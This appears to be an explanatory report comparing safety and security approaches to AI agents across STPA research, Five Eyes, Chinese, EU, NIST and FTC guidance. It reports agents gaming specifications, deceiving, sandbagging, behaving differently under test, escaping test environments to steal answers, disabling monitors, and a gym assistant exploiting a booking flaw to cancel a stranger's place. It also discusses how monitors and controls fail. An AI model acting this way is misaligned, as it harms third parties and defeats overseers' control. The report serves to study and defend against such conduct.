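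The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the early steps and adds deliberate causes to the last step. In the handbook's version, the analyst asks whether and how an adversary could introduce a flaw in the way a controller makes decisions. Members of Britain's NCSC commented on drafts of the handbook. Leveson (2020) went further and proposed a single definition covering both safety and security, and matching methods of analysis.

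Safety engineers who use STPA also analyze the worst case rather than the average, as security analysts do, but they don't have to assume an attacker. Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method" and tell analysts to keep an unsafe order on the list even if the system already has a safeguard against it.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to agents that use software tools. They begin with what each affected person values, define losses in terms of those values, and derive rules precise enough for software to enforce. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the treatment in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, though one could cause the same leak.

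The rules block some actions, require others, allow some freely, and allow others only with the user's consent. Software outside the agent checks each action before it happens, so safety doesn't depend on the agent following the rules. In a formal model of the calendar system, an automated search found private data leaking without the rules and no violations with them. The payments company's check on orders and delivery records is a rule of the same kind. Doshi and colleagues warn that the approach suits agents with narrow tasks, because a general-purpose agent could do too many things for anyone to write precise rules.

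Sources disagree about the cost of STPA. Leveson and Thomas report that it found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive and treats cost as the main obstacle to its use. Both may be right, since a method can be cheaper than its rivals and still too expensive for a small company. One way to reduce the cost is to have a language model do part of the analysis, but the model can make mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore applies STPA to such a tool, and one of the hazards it finds is that a tampered system description could steer the results.

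### The 2024 case for using both

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk should pursue both safety and security explicitly, because people who use one word for both tend to neglect one of them. They cite American medical devices, whose manufacturers already had to manage risk under safety rules. The Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress legislated on the subject in 2022. AI developers similarly overlooked security. In one language model's technical report, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security".

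Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security partly by what needs protection. Safety work protects the world from the AI system, while security work protects the system from hostile people. Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests works well against people who ask plainly, but determined attackers reword their requests until the chatbot complies. Qi and colleagues therefore regard the training as a gain in safety that leaves a security problem unsolved, and they want evaluators to report the two results separately.

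Security and safety aims sometimes conflict. Developers can train a model on examples built to deceive it, which makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. A payments agent trained this way might catch more forgeries but also delay more payments to honest suppliers.

Qi and colleagues draw their main historical comparison from nuclear technology. Negotiators handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the two fields developed different laws and habits of sharing information. American officials often found safety technology easier to share with other countries, because explaining their security measures could reveal weaknesses in their own systems. They had to define the boundary between safety and security carefully, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both. Qi and colleagues fear similar confusion if the United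 States proposes an "AI safety" agreement that also covers security and other countries expect the narrower meaning.

The nuclear comparison is a good reason to use clear terms, but a weaker reason to keep safety and security in separate institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the nuclear safety and security communities would benefit from working together more closely. The comparison is also of little use for understanding misalignment, because a reactor doesn't pursue goals or find ways around inspections.

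Qi and colleagues also put misalignment under safety. They mention a system that resists shutdown or seeks power, but call such risks "inherently speculative and futuristic". That description is out of date since the break-ins of 2026.

### Agents that adapt

Later researchers have paid more attention to how each kind of failure can lead to the other. Lin and colleagues, who built on the 2024 paper, describe an "adversarial cycle" in which an attacker exploits a known safety flaw, the developer fixes it, and the fix creates a new weakness. Criminals who learned that the payments agent prioritizes its queue could send it many invoices and hide their forgeries among them. The misaligned reward, which can cause losses without an attacker, would then also be a security vulnerability.

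In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside the company developing them. They first considered a numerical risk model but found that it failed at every stage. There is no accepted way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how readily models misbehave are still immature.

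One of the unsafe orders they identify is a command to stop the agent that comes after it has already done damage. The cause might be a slow decision procedure or a warning stuck in a queue, so a company could lose control even with a working off switch and attentive staff. They also found that the safety frameworks developers publish name someone who may expand an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it.

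Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation. The clerk who checks the payments agent's work should therefore look at the order and the delivery record before she reads the agent's reasons for paying.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they identified ways control could fail but did not show that any company has these problems. Other analysts might draw the diagrams differently. Carlucci and colleagues also note that one of their three methods, which traces how ordinary variations in people's work add up to an accident, assumes that everyone and everything involved is doing its best. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate that assumption.

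An analyst could model such an agent by adapting adversarial risk analysis, replacing the attacker's gain with the agent's reward. She would then work out which behaviour earns the agent the most reward under each set of defences. At the payments company, approving everything earns the most reward with or without the cap, but approving unmatched invoices earns nothing once the payment system sends them back to the queue.

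She would then ask what the agent might do next. If it can edit delivery records, it would earn the most reward by creating the missing ones, so the company should remove that access. This standard security measure, called least privilege, would here limit a loss that no attacker causes. The forecast could still be wrong, because a trained model doesn't always pursue exactly what its developers rewarded.

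## What cyber agencies tell organisations to do about AI agents

The NCSC and its partners published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, when most AI products answered questions or sorted data and few took actions on their own. The agencies wrote for companies that provide AI systems and divided their advice into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They advise providers to work out who might attack the system, check its suppliers, protect the finished model from theft and tampering, and then monitor the system's inputs and outputs.

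The agencies discussed AI systems that do things their makers never intended, but they mostly blamed attackers, who might use prompt injection or corrupt the training data. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published, has only a few lines that apply to a model misbehaving without an attacker's involvement. The agencies advise providers to consider what would happen if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", to restrict any AI component that can change files or send output to other systems, and to watch for gradual changes in behaviour that affect security. Their advice on releasing a model treats tests for safety and fairness as out of scope, so providers had to look elsewhere for guidance on testing whether a model pursued the wrong goal.

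### The joint guidance of May 2026

The six Five Eyes agencies published guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, about seven weeks before their leaders warned company boards about frontier models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, covers the behaviour of agents as well as attacks on them. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

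Privilege comes first, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a trusted party into misusing its authority. The agencies also warn that an attacker who steals an agent's credentials can impersonate it.

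Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. For example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier, the agent opens account functions that should require a new check for every request. Nothing separates the agent from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker reaches them too.

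The agencies list behavioural risks third and structural risks fourth. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw in how agents divide their work can make them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can gain access by writing a persuasive description for a tool.

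This group includes a passage on "rogue agents", by which the agencies mean agents that an attacker has compromised and that mislead the agents around them. The term does not refer here to systems that escape their owners' control, as readers of the AI safety literature might expect.

The last group is accountability. If several agents approve a wrong payment, the organisation may not be able to work out which one erred, because each handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented. An investigator can't simply rerun the case, because the same prompt may produce a different action. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them.

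### Gaming, deception and surprise

The scenario for behaviour risks is an odd choice, because the agent in it faithfully follows its instructions. An organisation has an agent install software updates and gives it write access to most files. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT team asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The failure is that the agent accepted instructions from the wrong person.

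The text after the scenario covers misalignment itself. The agencies define specification gaming much as AI researchers do, and illustrate it with an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time the system is running. Many security updates require a restart, which reduces uptime, so the agent might disable the updates. The system would then become easier to break into each time someone discovered a new flaw.

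Nobody attacks the agent in this example, but its shortcut helps anyone who later attacks the system, so even a narrow reading of a cyber agency's mandate would include it. The dental practice's booking agent shortened the recorded wait by leaving patients off the list. That doesn't help attackers, but it still meets the agencies' definition, which includes any shortcut that defeats the purpose of a goal. The agencies add that an agent may take a reasonable goal to extremes if nobody enforces limits, and may misread a vague request.

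The agencies go much further on deception than they did in 2023. They write that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their true capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or find a vulnerability and conceal it. The agencies word this carefully, describing actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive" (a sycophantic agent tells people what they want to hear). A false report that updates are installed leaves servers exposed whether or not software can intend to deceive.

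The agencies also suggest that an agent may behave well when it detects a test and worse at other times, because developers optimise agents to do well on important tests and agents can learn to adapt their behaviour to the situation. This makes test results a poor guide for buyers. Agents may also bypass system-level instructions (standing instructions from a developer or operator) to reach a goal.

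These passages are short, and the agencies don't name any systems or cite any experiments to support them. An IT manager who reads them learns that agents can deceive, but not how often they do it or which products are worst.

Emergent capabilities are abilities that the designers neither programmed nor expected. An agent might use several harmless tools in an unexpected order and turn a small error into a serious one. The agencies conclude that the risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment, which helps explain why many of their measures apply after the agent has started work.

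The last risks in the behaviour group also come from attackers, who may use prompt injection, poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. Grouping these attacks with misalignment is convenient for a defender who sees an agent deleting logs and doesn't yet know which of the two is the cause.

### What each measure is for

The agencies list more than 100 practices for developers, vendors and operators. The uptime agent is a useful test of the main ones.

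Least privilege limits the damage from any failure. An agent that restarts crashed programs doesn't need to change the update settings, so the organisation withholds that permission and the agent can't take the shortcut, however much it would help meet the agent's target. The agencies also want permissions that expire when a job ends and a new check before every privileged action, which would have protected the customer support system. They would forbid agents from changing their own permissions.

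Staged deployment limits the harm from problems that testing missed. The organisation starts the agent with few permissions and little independence, perhaps on ten unimportant servers, and extends both as it learns how the agent behaves. If the agent finds a way to skip updates in the first month, ten machines are at risk instead of 1,000. An agent that behaved well only when it detected a test might still pass every stage. The agencies advise developers to vary the timing and conditions of tests, and operators to check regularly whether an agent can get around its safeguards. Both practices should make such an agent easier to catch.

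The agencies say a person should approve any action that could do serious damage or is hard to undo, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself could classify disabling updates as routine maintenance. The agencies also want any request to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the malicious insider.

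Logging helps investigators identify which agent made a mistake and can also expose deception. The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, decisions and changes in permissions, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. Several independent monitors should compare an agent's reports with the system's own records. If the uptime agent reported that every server was up to date when the update service had been off for nine days, this comparison would reveal the discrepancy.

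The agencies also recommend comparing an agent's active goal with the approved one, to catch "goal drift". That check would miss the uptime agent, because it is pursuing the goal its owner approved.

Reversibility limits how long damage lasts. Operators should be able to return an agent to an earlier version, and should consider how easily they could undo each kind of action when choosing safeguards. Even if they can turn the updates back on in a moment, they may need months to undo a break-in that happened while the updates were off.

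Isolation keeps one agent's failure from spreading to others. A barrier between the support agent and the billing agents would have stopped the attacker from moving between them. In development, a sandbox (a closed test environment) lets engineers see what an agent does before it can affect anything real.

Only one of the listed practices mentions specification gaming by name. Developers should look for it through adversarial testing and reward modelling, in which they train a model to score an agent's behaviour, and should give the agent security constraints alongside performance goals. The uptime agent's goal might then be to keep the servers running while still installing every update within a week. Adding such a constraint changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas least privilege and isolation limit what it can do.

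### "Fundamentally IT systems"

The agencies tell organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". They run on hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

This makes practical sense. A company that left its agents to a new AI committee might forget to include the agents' logins in the security team's next account review. Existing access controls can also limit the damage from misalignment, as they would at the payments company.

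Even so, the agencies conclude more from this premise than it supports. When payroll software miscalculates someone's wages, engineers reproduce the error, correct the code and test it again. The agencies say that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts and may change its behaviour during a test, so engineers can't rely on reproducing the error or retesting. There may also be no faulty line of code to correct. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. They also acknowledge that analysing components separately is insufficient, which is why they recommend STPA.

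The weakness is clearest in their advice on incidents. The agencies say organisations should prepare procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", and compromise normally means that an attacker has got in. If the uptime agent disabled the updates, a security team following such a procedure might find no intruder, close the case and restart the same agent with the same target. The agencies also recommend going back to "known-good" behaviour when an agent becomes unpredictable. That advice might not cover the uptime agent, because it would quite predictably disable the updates again.

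The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It repeated many of the May measures but also called for "strong model alignment, safety testing and cyber security controls". The agencies had left safety testing out of scope in 2023. ASD did not explain how a business that buys an agent should judge its alignment.

According to ASD, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models got out of the test environment partly through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solution. ASD mentioned "unintended or deceptive behaviour" as a general risk of agents. It did not call the break-in specification gaming, although stealing the answers to a test, as ASD understood the models to have done, is a textbook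 case.

### Low-risk tasks only

The strictest advice in the May guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An organisation that followed this advice would reduce the harm from all five groups of risk without having to predict which one would cause trouble. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), repeats the restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks word for word.

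The rest of the guidance is hard to reconcile with it. The agencies first observe that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. They then advise that several agents should agree on a high-stakes action before a person approves it. In their conclusion, they advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones will follow.

ASD's July notice also tells organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding. It describes agents as a potential "force multiplier" for network defenders, though an agent defending a network is likely to need access to sensitive parts of it.

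One way to reconcile these passages is to treat the rule as temporary. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They give no test for when that has happened.

The agencies don't define "low-risk" either. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but whoever does this has to imagine what the agent might do, and may judge a task harmless because they haven't thought of a dangerous way to complete it.

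### The assistant that hacked a gym

Booking an exercise class is a very low-risk task. On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. When Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one user could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list.

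The software checked whether a user could make a booking or join a waiting list, but not whether the booking a user cancelled was their own, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew asked the assistant to put the stranger back on the waiting list, and it replied that it couldn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice the next day, relying on ABC's report. ASD identified the incident as a case of the "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" described in the May guidance, and quoted that guidance's warning about specification gaming. The agent had completed the task in a way that the user had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse. ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving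 them broad access, and to review and approve what they do, particularly when other people or outside services are involved.

Andrew had arguably followed the first piece of advice already. The task was trivial, and he had no reason to know about the flaw that made it dangerous. Limiting the assistant's permissions would not have helped much either, since the gym's software let it cancel strangers' bookings, not any permission Andrew had granted.

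Human approval fits the case better, although whether it worked would depend on how the request was worded. Andrew might well have refused if the assistant had asked whether to remove another customer, but he would probably have agreed if it had asked only whether to make the change to the waiting list.

ASD also advised businesses like the gym to scan their software for vulnerabilities and have "appropriate authentication processes". Information Age reports that the booking software lacked adequate authorisation checks, which determine what a user may do. Authentication only establishes who the user is, so if the assistant was using Andrew's login, the gym could have identified him correctly and still let him remove a stranger. A scan might have found this flaw, and fixing it would also have protected customers from people abusing the software.

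### China's framework and its single word for both

The cover of China's main guidance on AI risk translates *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, as "safety" in the English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote the guidance.

That committee, known as TC260, writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet, data and AI. It published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency response centre in September 2025. The contributors included leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework is not binding, but regulators and standards writers can build on it.

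Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers nearly 30 risks and sorts them, regardless of intent, by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its use, or in its wider effects on society. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the risks range from false answers and deepfakes to carbon emissions and AI that becomes self-aware. Version 1.0 had mentioned self-aware AI in 2024, as an extreme case in which AI escapes human control.

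Many of TC260's practical measures would be familiar to a Western network defender. It says developers should be able to return to an earlier version, companies should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deploying them, and operators should keep logs. It arranges more than 30 measures by life-cycle stage, much as the NCSC and its partners did in 2023, but adds a stage for the people who use AI.

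TC260 is more explicit about loss of control than the Five Eyes agencies, which don't use the term in their May guidance. An appendix to version 2.0 of its framework sets out principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which is that people should keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off, and "one-click control". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) credits the framework with recognising that catastrophe could come from malicious people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or from an AI that evades its creators' control, acquires resources and replicates itself.

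But the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is broader than the English one. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage of version 2.0 on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes cases where a machine no longer follows set rules or people's wishes from cases where people can no longer manage the machine. Andrew's assistant was out of control in the first sense, because it departed from his wishes, but he could still have switched it off.

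TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and urges vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can predict and control. Preventing loss of control is part of one of the framework's five governing principles, and a separate appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

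TC260's work is good evidence that cyber security specialists can cover AI that goes wrong by itself. The single word probably explains only part of why TC260 does so. TC260 also answers to a regulator responsible for AI, data and online content, and it had help from AI laboratories, whereas the Five Eyes agencies' cyber staff mainly defend networks.

The framework's breadth is also a poor guide to official priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said gaps remained in testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. CISA or the NCSC could have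 raised the same concerns.

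## What safety, standards and consumer bodies ask for

An organisation that buys an AI agent can restrict what the agent can access, and much of the Five Eyes agencies' May 2026 advice is about doing this. The buyer can rarely retrain the model or repeat the developer's tests. EU lawmakers put the main duties for the most capable models on developers, who can do both. American standards writers address developers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) together, and consumer law can apply to either.

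### The EU's code for the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission, quoted by ASIS International, includes "risks related to loss of control over the model" among them. The duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission can add a smaller model with equivalent abilities.

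The Act gives developers little detail on how to comply, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a risk management cycle for these models.

A developer begins by identifying the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber abilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control much as this comparison does, and include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals among the possible sources. They ask developers to consider a model's propensities (what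 it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software. In one loss-of-control scenario, the model disables the program that monitors it while working on the company's own code. The developer has to analyse how this could happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words. This flexibility is sensible because Carlucci and colleagues found no sound basis for calculating the probability of losing control. The testers must also consider that the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so they have to be as suspicious of it as security analysts are of an intruder.

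Next, the developer compares the results with acceptance criteria, set in advance as measurable tiers of risk. The criteria need a safety margin because the true rate of failure may be higher than the measured one. Suppose the developer will accept a model that disables its monitor in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. In 3,000 trials the model succeeds twice, a rate of one in 1,500. That is below the limit, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be more than twice the limit. If the model had never succeeded in 3,000 trials, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rate was below the limit, provided the model behaves in trials as it does in use. That condition fails if the model recognises a test, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't help.

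If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it or hold the model back. Samwald and colleagues list safety measures such as filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to a few users first. They also mention newer techniques for keeping a model's written reasoning readable and for stopping a model from undermining its other safeguards. A separate commitment covers security, mainly against theft of the model. The insider threats it covers include disloyal employees and a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages its work. After adding these measures, the developer repeats the assessment until every risk is acceptable.

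Finally, the developer reports to the EU AI Office before releasing the model. The report describes how the developer intends the model to behave, explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and states what would invalidate that explanation. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents.

Developers choose their own limits, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has reason to choose one the model will meet. But there is no agreed figure for tolerable loss-of-control risk that the Commission could have written in, and a fixed list of tests would have quickly become outdated. The compromise relies heavily on the AI Office's 38-person safety team to recognise when a developer's justification is weak.

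### What applies in December 2026

The code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are legally binding and took effect on 2 August 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code the default way to show compliance. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on the Safety and Security chapter to meet their systemic-risk obligations. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet those obligations and show by other means that it has. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

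The AI Office's enforcement powers begin in August 2026, but models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Deployers that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring have separate duties under the Act, including human oversight and keeping logs, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that part of the law.

This division of duties leaves out ordinary misalignment. The developer of the model inside the dental practice's booking agent could complete the whole cycle without considering waiting lists, because turning away a few dozen patients in one town is not a systemic risk. The practice manager, who chose the target that the agent gamed, has no duties under the code.

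### Security as one quality among seven

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would give the dental manager more usable guidance. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023 for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. In workshop slides, NIST (2026) describes the framework's purpose as managing risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", but lists it under cybersecurity-focused work.

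The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible for its AI systems and how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it chooses how to test for those harms, and under "manage" it decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them.

At the dental practice, mapping would mean asking what happens to a patient who never gets onto the list. The manager might then measure the wait from the patient's first call instead of from the day the agent records their name. To manage the remaining risk, she would need someone with the authority to switch the agent off. NIST asks for a way to disengage or deactivate systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. She could do all of this without deciding whether the agent is malfunctioning, misaligned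 or under attack.

NIST lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners are almost entirely about the third item, security and resilience. NIST treats the first, validity and reliability, as the foundation for the others, and the booking agent does not meet it. The agent may be secure against attackers, but that is of little use to patients because it doesn't do what the practice needs.

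The list also shows conflicts that a security document can leave out. For example, logs that help an investigator reconstruct an agent's actions may contain patients' private details. NIST tells organisations to weigh such conflicts themselves.

The NIST framework also lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate. An organisation could apply all four functions carefully, decide that turning patients away is an acceptable risk, and still be following the framework. Political control also affects the framework's contents. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

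### When an agent misbehaves in training

The framework predates capable agents and has little on what a developer should do immediately after an agent breaks out of a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, covers that situation. Two of its three authors are cyber agencies, so it is evidence of what standards and security staff can write together, but not of what NIST would have written alone.

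Its central term is "control incident", which the agencies use for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, either on the task or to keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If someone uses prompt injection to make an agent steal a file, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

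The May guidance prepared organisations for "agent compromise", which implies an intruder, while the October definition also covers incidents without one. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or to data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company unprompted. A control incident can also have nothing to do with hacking, and the agencies' examples are unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

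The gym-booking assistant probably meets the definition, since cancelling a stranger's place broke an obvious but unstated limit. The dental agent is less clear because it stayed within its task and permissions. Whether leaving names off a list compromises an "implicit" policy depends on how broadly one reads "implicit". The definition fits agents that exceed their limits better than agents that stay within them but do the task badly.

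*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

Most of the preparation is familiar security work. The developer gives the agent only the access it needs, runs the test on disposable machines, and sends any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. The developer also blocks routes agents could use to message each other or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and builds and rehearses a way to stop the agent quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. That assumption would have been useful earlier. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI,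 Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

Two of the preparations have less to do with ordinary network defence. The developer should tell the agent plainly what the task covers and what is off limits, since an AI model, unlike a human intruder, may well be influenced by such instructions. The developer should also have both people and AI systems attack the safeguards before relying on them. The agencies allow AI systems to do this only where straying outside the task couldn't harm critical systems, because the AI tester might escape as well.

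The developer watches for unexpected activity and checks that its monitors work. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress earlier in October that leading companies relied on AI for this almost entirely, because people can't read so much data. The advice is therefore hard to follow. A company could have people read only a sample, or only what an AI monitor flags, but if the monitor missed the escape, people reading only what it flagged would miss it too.

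During an incident, the developer collects evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity, then checks and strengthens the agent's containment before it resumes work. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. The last stage is coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

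Better containment would keep the agent in this test from reaching the internet again, but it wouldn't make the agent less likely to try. If the developer had rewarded the agent for solving the task by any route, the developer would also need to change that reward. Otherwise, a customer with weaker containment may later find that the agent still tries to reach the internet.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but added that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. The NSA (2026), announcing the document four days later, encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. But a dental clinic, for example, can't reasonably run all its software on disposable machines. The NSA's three examples of harm (unsanctioned network activity, data theft and break-ins) are all computer security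 problems, although the document covers other problems too.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the tasks ahead. More than 400 people attended the May 2026 workshop, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In March, after three other workshops and a review of the literature on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) had reported repeated calls for more guidance. So the organisations that run agents day to day have the least specific advice on how to notice when one has gone wrong.

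### Consumer protection after the event

The FTC doesn't tell companies how to build an agent. Companies often learn from FTC investigations how the ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to new products.

A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim or leaves something out in a way that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to harm in either case, so the difference between safety and security, which depends on intent, matters much less to its lawyers than to a network defender.

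The FTC has applied the unfairness test to AI that went wrong without an attacker. In December 2023 it accused the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow them around shops or tell them to leave. It said Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security purposes for five years. The FTC held Rite Aid responsible as the deployer, even though the company had bought the system from outside suppliers.

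In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, which a cybersecurity agency would have no reason to ask. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect a particular company of breaking the law.

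The FTC's 2026 investigation is more pointed. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation does not mean that either company did anything wrong.

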